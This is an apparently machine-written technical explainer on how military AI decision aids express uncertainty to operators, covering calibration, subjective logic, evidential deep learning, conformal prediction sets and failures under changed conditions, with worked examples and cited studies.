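# How AI decision aids represent uncertainty to military operators

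## What does a military decision aid need to tell its operator about uncertainty?

A decision aid is software that informs or advises a person who still makes the decision. Armed forces use such aids to recognise objects in images, combine reports, forecast events and draft plans. Many of the newer ones use machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The operator is the person using the aid, who may be a soldier, watch officer, analyst or planner. All of the aid's output is uncertain to some degree. An uncertainty representation is the form this uncertainty takes in the machine and on the screen, such as a percentage, a word like "likely", a blurred symbol on a map or a list of possible answers.

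Much of the research on this subject grew out of multi-domain operations, which are military operations coordinated across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes information in these operations as flowing up through a stack of layers. The bottom layer consists of sensors and human reports. Above it, algorithms detect and identify objects such as vehicles and buildings, a fusion layer combines the detections into an estimate of the current situation, and a top layer predicts what may happen next. Each layer uses the output of the one below, so a forecast or plan can depend on an uncertain reading of a single blurred photograph without anyone being able to see that uncertainty.

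### Four jobs for a decision aid

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants from the United States Military Academy and the general public had ten or seven seconds to classify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. They received high- or low-confidence advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and some of the high-confidence advice was wrong.

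The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, fuses, or combines, separate systems, data streams and intelligence into one picture for U.S. commanders and speeds up their targeting. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited the system with helping U.S. forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. In any fused picture, a map symbol with no further information looks the same whether it is based on three sensors that agree or on a single old report.

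*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) illustrates forecasting with an invented case in which a commander on a peacekeeping mission must send medical supplies across a divided city. The aid forecasts whether each of three routes is safe, using only 100 days of records.

Planning aids propose courses of action. In a U.S. Air Force experiment named DASH-2, AI tools drafted ten plans for striking a set of targets in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to draft three, but not all of the AI plans would work (Breaking Defense, 2025). Results from the later DASH-3 were much better. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and that it took under a minute, compared with 48% for people, who took around 19 minutes. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent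 Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Even a 97% rate describes a tool's plans overall, so an officer looking at a single plan also needs some indication of whether that plan is likely to work.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, seeing a thousand tosses of a fair coin does not help predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it.

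Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the difference between mixed evidence and missing evidence by picturing a classifier's training images as points on a sheet of paper, with crosses for one class, circles for the other, and similar images close together. If a new image lands among the crosses, the classifier should confidently label it a cross. If it lands where many crosses and many circles lie side by side, the classifier should give even odds, which are well founded because the training data contain many similar images from both classes. If it lands far from every point, the classifier should have little belief in either class. An operator who sees only "50% cross, 50% circle" cannot tell whether the even odds reflect many similar training images or a lack of them.

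These two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If an image is a toss-up between labels, more training images of the same sort would not help, but another sensor or a closer look might. If an image is unlike anything in the training data, it is sensible to set the label aside and ask a person.

Researchers differ on which uncertainty counts as epistemic and which as aleatoric. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, count a noisy image as a source of epistemic uncertainty because it looks unlike the training set. Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, attach "epistemic" to the model and "aleatoric" to the data, which would make the same noisy image a source of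 aleatoric uncertainty. They also suspect that both categories are too broad to help with a decision, and they prefer to sort information by what is wrong with it, such as whether it is corrupt, incomplete, inconsistent or imprecise. That seems right for operators, since a watch officer can do more with "this report is incomplete" than with "epistemic".

### What an 80% alert is worth

A decision aid is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose it flags 100 vehicles, giving each an 80% probability of being hostile. If 80 are hostile, those probabilities are calibrated. If only 60 are, the aid is overconfident. Calibration has to be checked over many alerts, because even a calibrated aid's 80% alerts are wrong one time in five.

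The calibrated aid marks all 100 alerts 80%, so its operator can't tell which 20 are more likely to be false. Another aid might mark 50 of these alerts 98% and the other 50 62%. If 49 of the first group and 31 of the second prove right, the total is still 80 and this aid is also calibrated. If the staff can check only 50 alerts before anyone acts, with the first aid they have to pick at random and should expect to catch about ten of the 20 false alerts. With the second, they can check the 50 alerts marked 62% and catch 19.

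The graded marks add discrimination, the separation of right answers from wrong ones. *What large language models know and what people think they know* measures discrimination separately from calibration, because an aid can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose 5% of the vessels in a strait are hostile. An aid that marks every vessel with this base rate, regardless of the evidence about that vessel, is calibrated but useless for choosing which vessel to watch.

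Good calibration alone is therefore not enough for an operator. The aid's confidence scores also need to vary between cases, with higher scores for judgments more likely to be correct.

### From the machine's reliability to the operator's trust

Trust calibration means matching one's trust in an aid to how reliable it is in the case at hand. Calibrated trust should lead to appropriate reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People rely on aids both too much and too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using an algorithm that does better than people, often after seeing it make a mistake.

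Marusich and colleagues collect evidence that a person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next, that failures change trust more than successes do, and that these changes shrink as the person gains experience with a system of constant reliability. Smaller adjustments are reasonable while reliability stays constant, but when it changes, trust can lag well behind. For example, an operator who has learned over months that an aid is right nine times in ten may trust it too much after its accuracy drops to six in ten. Most of these studies used systems of constant reliability, so the evidence on rapid change is thin.

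Tomsett and colleagues consider operators who have not had months to learn where a system tends to make errors. Coalitions form quickly, and an analyst may have to use a partner's unfamiliar software on data unlike anything in its training set. Tomsett and colleagues call for rapid trust calibration, in which the operator decides how much to trust each output as it comes. To make that possible, they want the screen to show an explanation of how the system produced the output and an estimate of the output's uncertainty, and they use a vehicle-recognition scenario to argue for including both.

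### Two misleading vehicles

An analyst is using cameras in forward positions to assess enemy activity. A neural network, a kind of machine-learning model, sorts the vehicles in the images by type. Most images resemble the training data and are far from the boundary between types, and the network labels them correctly with low epistemic uncertainty, but two images are harder to classify.

In one case, the network misidentifies a vehicle because of its paint. The network learned in training to rely on camouflage patterns to tell vehicle types apart, and this vehicle has a pattern that points to the wrong type. A percentage may not help here, because the pattern is familiar and the network may well give a confident label. The operator, an analyst, needs to know the evidence behind the label. An explanation shows the analyst that the label depends on the camouflage. The analyst knows that the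 enemy uses several patterns and paints them on any type of vehicle, and so infers that the label may be mistaken.

The other image shows a vehicle in a pattern that the enemy has only just developed, so no training image contains it. The network still produces a label, but with high epistemic uncertainty, which is a sign that the analyst should not trust the label. An explanation alone could do harm here. The network cannot meaningfully relate the image to the ones it trained on, so the features that an explanation picks out may be meaningless too. The operator needs to know that the input lies outside the aid's training, and should then turn to other sources. Knowing what is new about the input would also help. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a single unfamiliar feature and a new combination of familiar features may call for different inquiries.

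They admit that the example is contrived and oversimplified. It also depends on techniques that were unreliable when they wrote. Some methods for explaining neural networks had failed basic sanity checks, and estimates of epistemic uncertainty depend so heavily on prior assumptions that it is hard to say what a correct estimate would be. The explanation in the camouflage case also works only because the analyst happens to know how the enemy paints its vehicles. An analyst without that knowledge could find the same highlighted paintwork reassuring.

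### Where the doubt comes from

The supply-route case of Kaplan and colleagues shows why an operator needs to know the source of uncertainty as well as the amount. One faction in the city is mostly friendly to the peacekeepers and the other is mostly hostile. Route A runs through the friendly district, Route C through the hostile one, and Route B along the border between them, past a market with a surveillance camera. High attendance at a faction's civic centre is a sign of hostility. Violence at the market is likely only when both factions are hostile.

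The aid divides each forecast into belief that the route is safe, belief that it is dangerous, and a remainder assigned to neither. This notation comes from subjective logic, a calculus for probabilities that are themselves uncertain. When attendance at both civic centres is normal, the forecasts depend on the camera as follows.

| Forecast (safe / danger / uncommitted) | Camera: normal activity | Camera: violence | Camera: activity the network cannot classify |
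|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.66 / 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.88 / 0.09 / 0.03 |
| Route B | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.79 / 0.08 / 0.13 |
| Route C | 0.54 / 0.37 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.37 / 0.09 | 0.55 / 0.36 / 0.09 |

When the camera indicates violence, almost half of the forecast for Route B is uncommitted, because violence at the market together with normal attendance at both centres is so rare that hardly any of the 100 recorded days bear on it. The last column is more misleading. Route B's figure for safety is 0.79, but it could rise to 0.91 or fall to 0.02 if someone established what was happening at the market. The uncommitted share, only 0.13, doesn't reflect this and makes the forecast look good enough to act on. A commander would need to know that the doubt comes from the camera and that a person could probably resolve it by watching the footage.

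In the story, the aid flags the camera as the source, and the commander's team watches the video and finds a crowd performing a synchronised dance that the network never trained on. Local experts identify the dance as a ritual the two groups use to prepare for an attack on a common outside enemy, and the supplies travel under heavy escort. The demonstration is theoretical, its numbers are invented, and no real commander read such a message, but it makes a good case that the message would be worth having.

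### The form of the message

Tomsett and colleagues borrow a scheme from communication research that divides communication into who says what, in what form, to whom and with what effect. Their own proposal specifies the "what" but not the form. Cassenti and Kaplan (2021), both then at the Army Research Laboratory, address the form in *Robust uncertainty representation in human-AI collaboration*. They start from the premise that in most Army applications an AI works with at least one human user, and full automation is rare. They therefore propose that an AI should represent uncertainty in a way that fits human preferences as closely as possible, so that the person and the machine perform at their best together.

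They want users to see base rates. Statistical methods often start from a base rate and adjust it as evidence from the particular context comes in, until with enough evidence the base rate has little effect. Suppose that 10% of vessels in general are hostile, and that the aid gives this base rate the weight of ten past cases, one of them hostile. Two vessels have since appeared in the present context, both hostile, so the estimate for the next one is (1 + 2) / (10 + 2), or 25%. In another context the aid has records of 190 vessels, 49 of them hostile, and the estimate is (1 + 49) / (10 + 190), again 25%. An operator who sees only "25%" both times can't tell that the first estimate is mostly the general base rate and would shift noticeably with a third sighting, while the second rests almost wholly on local experience.

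People may not use base rates well even when they are given them. Psychologists have long found that people neglect base rates when they judge probabilities, though stating the figures as counts of events reduces some of these errors. Cassenti and Kaplan therefore call for experiments to test how well users understand different representations that include base rates, possibly with different kinds of training in how to read them.

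The proposal does not distinguish between the format people prefer and the format that helps them decide best, and these may differ. Format may also matter less than the proposal implies. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found that showing uncertainty helped people decide, but that its format made no meaningful difference.

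### Four senses of "robust"

An uncertainty representation is "robust", the word Cassenti and Kaplan use in their title, if it still guides decisions well under bad conditions. Military work involves several kinds of bad conditions. Tomsett and colleagues list the ones they expect in a coalition operation, and Preece and Cerutti give a similar list for multi-domain operations. Together, the two lists give four senses of "robust".

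1. Robust to thin evidence. Operations may produce a great deal of data, but nobody has the time to clean and label it all for training. A robust representation keeps a 25% that rests on two sightings distinct from a 25% that rests on 190.
2. Robust to changed conditions. The data that a model meets in use may differ from the data it trained on, which is known as distribution shift. Marks that were calibrated last month may not be calibrated in a new city, and the operator needs some sign of the change.
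3. Robust to deception. Adversaries may manipulate data to confuse the aid and, through it, the people who use it. An enemy who discovered that the network in the vehicle scenario relies on paint could simply repaint its vehicles in familiar patterns, and the labels would then be wrong without any rise in the stated uncertainty.
4. Robust to hurried or untrained users. The operator may be using a partner's software for the first time, with seconds to decide. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported.

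A representation can be robust in one of these senses and fail in another. The three-part route forecast works well when evidence is thin, but it shows the commander nine numbers. The participants who had seven seconds to classify an aircraft would hardly have had time to read that many.

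## How can a machine express how little it knows?

Suppose patrols have searched five fishing boats leaving a harbour at night and found weapons on four of them. Along the whole coast, about one boat in five carries weapons. When a sixth boat leaves the harbour, a decision aid has to estimate for the watch officer how likely it is to be carrying weapons. Developers can encode that estimate as a single probability, a distribution over probabilities, a subjective opinion, a range of probabilities or a list of possible answers. The richer encodings can express more than a single probability can, but they depend on assumptions that the officer usually won't see on the screen.

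### A single probability

A single number, such as 63%, is compact, and an officer can compare it across boats or use it in deciding whether a search is worthwhile. But like the 50% in the example of the crosses and circles, it doesn't show how much evidence is behind it.

The limitation arises because probability theory requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. An analyst with no evidence either way therefore still has to divide all the probability between them. Jøsang (2013) points out in *Subjective Logic* that people may then make up a figure, and that conclusions drawn from it will be unreliable.

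A single probability is also only as good as the model that computes it, and machine-learning models often give biased probabilities. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to train a second function to correct them. This can improve calibration, but the corrected probability still doesn't show how much data lay behind any one alert.

### A distribution over probabilities

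Let p be the long-run share of boats from this harbour that carry weapons. Nobody knows p, but the five searches make some values more plausible than others. A distribution over probabilities, or second-order distribution, gives a weight to every possible value of p. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is the beta distribution, whose height at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

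The numbers α and β work like counts of cases for and against. The mean is α / (α + β), and the curve gets narrower as the counts grow. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations, which measure spread, are 0.12 and 0.04. The Dirichlet distribution extends this to questions with more than two possible answers, such as the type of a vehicle, by using one count per answer.

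This encoding assumes that past cases resemble the next one and that each adds independent evidence. If all five boats belonged to one smuggling ring, the searches should add fewer than five counts. The developer also has to choose starting values for α and β before any evidence comes in.

### Subjective opinions

Subjective logic takes those starting values from a base rate and puts the result in a form that people may find easier to read. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, built it from probability calculus and an older theory of belief. A subjective opinion consists of the three shares used in the supply-route forecasts, here called belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u, the uncommitted share), together with the base rate (a). With r observations in favour and s against, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022), in *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, give these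 formulas:

- b = r / (r + s + W)
- d = s / (r + s + W)
- u = W / (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, the number of observations the base rate counts for. It is normally 2 for yes-or-no questions. The aid gets back to a single figure, the projected probability, by multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate and adding the result to the belief: b + a × u.

For the boats, r is 4, s is 1, W is 2 and a is 0.2. Belief is 4/7, disbelief is 1/7 and uncertainty is 2/7. The projected probability is 4/7 + 0.2 × 2/7, or about 0.63. The matching beta distribution has α = r + aW = 4.4 and β = s + (1 − a)W = 2.6, and its mean is also 0.63. The table compares these values with those before any search and after 500 searches with the same proportion of finds.

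| Searches (weapons / none) | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability | Matching distribution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Beta(0.4, 1.6) | 0.23 |
| 4 / 1 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.63 | Beta(4.4, 2.6) | 0.17 |
| 400 / 100 | 0.797 | 0.199 | 0.004 | 0.80 | Beta(400.4, 101.6) | 0.02 |

With no searches, the projected probability equals the base rate. As searches accumulate, it moves towards 0.8, the share of searched boats that carried weapons, because u, the weight given to the base rate, shrinks. If the coastwide base rate were 50% instead of 20%, the projected probability would be 0.50 with no searches, 0.71 with five and still 0.80 with 500.

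The greater the uncertainty, the further the next observation will move the estimate. One more search that finds no weapons would lower the five-search estimate from 0.63 to 0.55, but would hardly change the 500-search estimate. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty also distinguish the two vessels in the previous section that were each 25% likely to be hostile. The vessel assessed from two local sightings has belief 0.17, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.83, while the one assessed from 190 has belief 0.245, disbelief 0.705 and uncertainty 0.05.

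Swartout (2018), in *Army researchers suggest uncertainty may be key in battlefield decision making*, describes Army Research Laboratory work in which Jin-Hee Cho and Sibel Adali extended subjective logic to people who share noisy, unverified information in a network. They concluded that high uncertainty can let small pieces of good information have more effect, as long as people are not biased towards false information. This finding comes from a formal model and is only weak evidence of how commanders behave.

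The prior weight W matters a great deal when evidence is thin. The previous section gave the base rate the weight of ten cases. With W = 10, the same evidence and base rate from the five searches would yield a projected probability of 0.40 instead of 0.63. The mathematical justification for the usual W = 2 is that, with a base rate of one half, it makes the starting distribution flat, so every value of p is equally plausible. With a base rate of 0.2, however, the starting distribution is concentrated near zero.

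Questions with many possible answers need a further adjustment. A flat start over 100 vehicle types requires W = 100. After 100 observations of one type and none of any other, an aid would still give that type a probability of only about one half, which Jøsang and colleagues call highly counter-intuitive. They therefore start W at the number of possible answers and make it fall quickly towards 2 as evidence arrives. With three possible answers, W drops from 3 to 2.1 once each has been observed once.

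### Intervals and sets of distributions

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, object that much of this restates older ideas in new terms. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one, so any two of them fix the third, and together they contain the same information as the interval from b to b + u, which for the boats is 0.57 to 0.86. In Dempster–Shafer theory, an older theory of belief that Jøsang drew on, the lower end is the "belief" in a statement and the upper end is its "plausibility", and the two are usually treated as bounds on the statement's probability. Jøsang has argued that they cannot be bounds, because nobody can determine the probability of a real event with certainty. Dezert and colleagues consider that reading unconventional and disputable.

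The projected probability is b + a × u, so it rises from 0.57 to 0.86 as the base rate a goes from 0 to 1. The interval therefore contains every estimate that an officer could reach from these five searches without committing to a base rate, given W = 2. But p has about a 44% chance of lying outside the interval, because the beta distribution for the boats puts about 36% of its weight below 0.57 and another 8% above 0.86. A display that printed "57% to 86%" without explanation would invite officers to trust the range much more than they should.

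A credal set generalises the interval to a set of probability distributions. One way to build it is to start with several distributions instead of one and update each on the evidence. If the coastal command knows only that the base rate lies between 10% and 40%, updating on the five searches gives estimates from 0.60 to 0.69. The aid can report that range without assuming a more precise base rate.

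Dempster–Shafer theory can also represent evidence that does not separate two answers. For example, sensor data might rule out a tank but not distinguish a truck from a bus. A Dirichlet distribution has to assign weight to truck and bus separately, but a belief function can assign it to "truck or bus" as a unit. An example from Dezert and colleagues, adapted here to vehicles, assigns 0.10 to tank, 0.15 to truck, 0.05 to bus, 0.10 to tank or truck, 0.10 to tank or bus, 0.20 to truck or bus and 0.30 to any of the three. The interval for "tank" runs from 0.10, the weight assigned specifically to tank, to 0.60, which is 1 minus the 0.40 assigned to answers that exclude a tank.

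Turning such an interval into one number requires another assumption. If the software divides each shared weight equally among the vehicles it covers, the probability of a tank is 0.30. If it first simplifies the question to "tank or not" and then gives the tank a third of the uncommitted 0.50, the probability is 0.27. The difference is small here, but it comes entirely from the method of calculation.

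Representing uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, requires fewer initial assumptions, but someone must then decide whether to act on the set's average, its worst case or something else. The set can also be too wide to be useful. Hofman and colleagues tested several ways of building credal sets and found that the sets had to be larger to include the true distribution more often.

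### How neural networks produce these outputs

Most aids that recognise objects have no table of searched boats to count. An ordinary neural network turns an image into one probability per label, which is the simplest of the encodings. Developers have to add something to get a measure of ignorance.

One method is to train an ensemble of networks, each from different random starting values, and compare their outputs. If two networks each give an image a 50% chance of showing a tank, both outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one network gives 95% and the other gives 5%, the average is still 50%, but the networks have learned different things about images of this kind. A common measure takes the uncertainty of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The result is 0 bits for the first pair and about 0.71 bits for the second. Researchers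 treat this difference as epistemic uncertainty.

Bayesian methods treat the same idea more formally. The developer starts with a probability distribution over all possible settings of the network's parameters and updates it on the training data. The prediction is an average over every setting, weighted by how plausible each setting is given the data. This average is impractical to compute exactly for large networks, so developers approximate it, for example by running one network many times with different random parts switched off.

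Both methods multiply the computing needed for each image. This is a drawback in the coalition operations that Tomsett and colleagues envisage, where software must run on low-power devices spread across an unreliable network. They list evidential learning as a promising alternative, because one network can produce a subjective opinion directly.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced this approach for classification in 2018. The network outputs a non-negative number for each label, and the software treats these numbers as counts of observations. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic, which is the same as for the boats. The original version gives every label an equal base rate and sets W to the number of labels. With three vehicle types, W is 3, so outputs of 12, 2 and 1 give a total of 15 + 3 = 18. Uncertainty is 3/18, or 0.17, and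 the probabilities are 0.72, 0.17 and 0.11. Outputs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give an uncertainty of 0.75 and probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

### What evidential networks measure

The counts for the boats came from real searches. An evidential network's "evidence" is a number the network learns to produce during training, and the training images have correct labels but no correct amount of evidence to learn from. Critics have therefore asked what the number means.

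*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derives what a wide class of these networks learns under ideal training. For each image, training steers the network towards a fixed Dirichlet distribution. Its counts are the starting values plus the true label probabilities multiplied by 1/λ, where λ is a setting that the developer chooses. This target does not depend on the amount of training data. If λ is 0.01, then 1/λ is 100, and training steers a three-label network towards an uncertainty of 3/103, about 0.03, on familiar images. The 100 comes from the developer's setting, so an operator would be wrong to take 0.03 to mean "about a hundred past cases".

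Experiments by Shen and colleagues supported this. When they trained networks on larger samples, test accuracy rose but the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant, whereas genuine epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. Changing λ also changed the aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the world. They conclude that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because training encourages high total evidence on familiar images and leaves it lower on unfamiliar ones.

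Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They defined a reference distribution that a faithful method should estimate and showed that evidential methods do not estimate it. They also explained that the methods could do well in earlier tests because detecting unfamiliar images only requires a network to give them higher uncertainty than familiar ones, whatever the exact values. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), including Kaplan, one of the method's inventors, found in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* that the method mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They suspected that the cause was a term in the training objective that penalises misleading evidence.

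Defenders of evidential learning have replied in several ways. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies it to search-engine clicks, accepts the proofs against the method but still uses it as a heuristic. In theory, some versions of the training objective reward a network for putting all its weight on a single distribution, which would represent no doubt. Stopping the training early and rewarding spread-out distributions can prevent this and leave a useful approximation.

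Liu and colleagues instead argue that the uncertainty figure measures "distributional" uncertainty, meaning doubt about the label probabilities for this input when the network itself is taken as given. They concede that the figure does not fall to zero with unlimited data. In their experiments it rose and fell with other measures of distributional uncertainty, while the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble followed a different pattern. This position is coherent, but it leaves out doubt about whether the network has learned enough, and capturing that doubt was what made the method attractive when evidence is thin.

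Other researchers have tried to repair the training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) addresses a fault that stops a network from learning from images to which it assigns no evidence. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) addresses the opposite fault, in which the standard method turns random noise into large amounts of spurious evidence. In a more thorough remedy, Shen and colleagues train many networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The final network's uncertainty does shrink as data accumulate, and it still needs only one run per image, but training takes much more computation.

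Hofman and colleagues compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one test, each method could decline to classify the images it rated most uncertain. The two evidential methods did worse than an ordinary single network on this test and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. They date from 2018 and 2020, so the results do not show whether later repairs work. One member of the team, Eyke Hüllermeier, had also co-written some of the earlier criticism. The best methods in both tests included some that output distributions over probabilities and some that output credal sets. For declining doubtful images, the choice of encoding seemed to matter less than how well developers had built the underlying ensemble.

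An aid might still use evidential uncertainty to choose which images a person should check first, if tests on that system show that the ranking works. But it should not display the uncertainty value next to opinions computed from real counts as though both meant the same thing.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers, and guarantees how often such lists contain the truth. It avoids the question of what a model's uncertainty means, and it works with any model that can score the possible answers. For a target of 90%, a developer could proceed as follows, with a common score that *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) also uses.

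1. Set aside 99 images with correct labels that the model did not train on.
2. Give each image a score equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct label. A high score means that the model gave the truth little probability.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose that it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, list every label whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives tank 0.60, truck 0.25, bus 0.10 and car 0.05, the set is "tank or truck".

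The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new image is of the same kind as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model will produce large sets. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the images carries no information, and the guarantee can fail if conditions change after the developer sets the threshold.

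The 90% guarantee is an average over images, so it may not hold for the type of image on the screen. Suppose that nine in ten images come from daylight cameras and one in ten from night cameras. If every daylight set contained the correct label and every night set missed it, the average would still be 90%. The guarantee would be met, but an officer looking at a night image would always get a set without the correct label.

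Real data show a milder form of the same problem. Hofman and colleagues used image collections that several people had labelled, and treated the share of votes for each label as its true probability. This let them check whether the labels in each image's set accounted for at least 90% of the probability. On one collection, micebone, four conformal methods all averaged about 90% coverage, but only 74% to 79% of images met the 90% standard. On synthetic data, the share was 61% to 64%. The method that did best on micebone also gave the largest sets, averaging 1.8 labels against about 1.5 for the others.

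A prediction set also leaves out information that the other encodings keep. The set "tank or truck" does not show which is more likely, or whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance.

### Sets built by a person and a model

Noorani and colleagues extend conformal prediction to cases where a person first proposes a set of labels. The model may then remove labels from that set and add ones the person missed. The developer limits how often the model may remove the correct label when the person included it, and sets a minimum for how often the model must add the correct label when the person left it out.

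To meet both limits, the developer splits the calibration cases by whether the person's list contained the correct label and computes a separate threshold for each group. For a new case, the model applies one threshold to the labels the person proposed and the other to all remaining labels. Noorani and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities were known, a two-threshold rule like this would give the smallest sets that satisfy both limits.

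They tested the method on 1,200 photographs blurred with different amounts of visual noise. At the highest level, the two labels that human annotators chose most often included the correct one 80% of the time. The limits allowed the model to remove about 5% of these correct labels and required it to add about 70% of those that were missing. The joint sets should therefore include the correct label 90% of the time (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70), and they did, while shrinking from 2 labels to an average of 1.49. The model's own sets averaged 1.65 labels for about the same accuracy.

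The quality of the language model made a large difference in a test on medical diagnosis. The original lists averaged about two diagnoses and included the correct one 87% of the time. GPT-5 raised that rate to 93% and shortened the lists to an average of 1.65 diagnoses. The weaker GPT-4o had to lengthen the lists to an average of 3.14 to reach the same rate.

No individual expert took part in these tests. The "human" lists for the photographs pooled many annotators' answers, those for the diagnoses came from a rule-based system, and a third test, on crime rates, used correct answers with random noise added. A watch officer might propose different lists after learning that the model would edit them. Noorani and colleagues offer a version that adapts to such changes by adjusting its thresholds after every case, but it needs the correct answer each time, which in military operations may come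 late or never. The method also protects the person's judgment only on average, so an officer whose list has just lost a label can't tell whether this is one of the few cases in which the model removed the right one.

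## Do uncertainty estimates hold up when conditions change, reports overlap or an enemy deceives?

However an aid represents uncertainty, someone has to check its estimates against what was actually true in many cases. The results apply only to similar conditions, and military conditions rarely stay the same for long.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an aid gives a vehicle an 80% probability of being hostile, it scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, when the vehicle is hostile and 0.8², or 0.64, when it is not. An aid that states 50% every time scores 0.25.

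The table applies this to the first section's aids that each flagged 100 vehicles. Its last column gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed rates.

| Stated probabilities | Vehicles that proved hostile | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all 100 | 80 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 98% for 50, 62% for 50 | 49 and 31 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 80% for all 100 | 60 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

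The aid with graded marks has a better Brier score than the one that marks everything 80%, although both are calibrated, because the score also measures discrimination. But the score can't show whether an aid lacks calibration or discrimination, and it depends heavily on the cases. The useless aid that gave every vessel in the strait a 5% probability of being hostile would score 0.0475, better than any aid in the table, because hostile vessels are rare there. Brier scores are therefore only comparable between aids that judged the same cases.

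A calibration plot shows at which confidence levels an aid's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. The tester groups predictions into bins by stated confidence, then plots the share that were right in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the aid is calibrated and below it if the aid is overconfident. The expected calibration error summarises the plot as the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions.

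That average can hide a serious fault, so *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) also reports the largest gap in any bin. Suppose an aid labels 900 images at 60% confidence and gets 540 right, then labels 100 at 95% and gets only 65 right. The expected calibration error is 0.03, which looks excellent, but the largest gap is 0.30, and it affects the labels that staff are most likely to act on without checking. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that the result depends on how the tester draws the bins and is unreliable on small test sets.

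Errors can also cancel within a bin, as they did between daylight and night images in the prediction-set example. If an aid gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of day and night images, and is correct on 90% of the day images and 70% of the night ones, its point lies exactly on the diagonal.

### Why models are confidently wrong in new places

A network learns to use anything that separates the labels in its training data, even if it is unrelated to the object. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A modern network identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network on the remaining border of ground, it still got 73.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

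In tests on a larger collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network trained on images from two simple scenes was right 96.8% of the time on further images from those scenes, but 22.8% of the time in three cluttered new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes.

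When the network's accuracy falls, its probabilities don't necessarily fall too. They usually come from comparing the scores of the labels it was trained on, and they have to add up to 100%. An object of a type outside the training data therefore still gets one of those labels, and the probability can be high if the object shares features with the type the label names.

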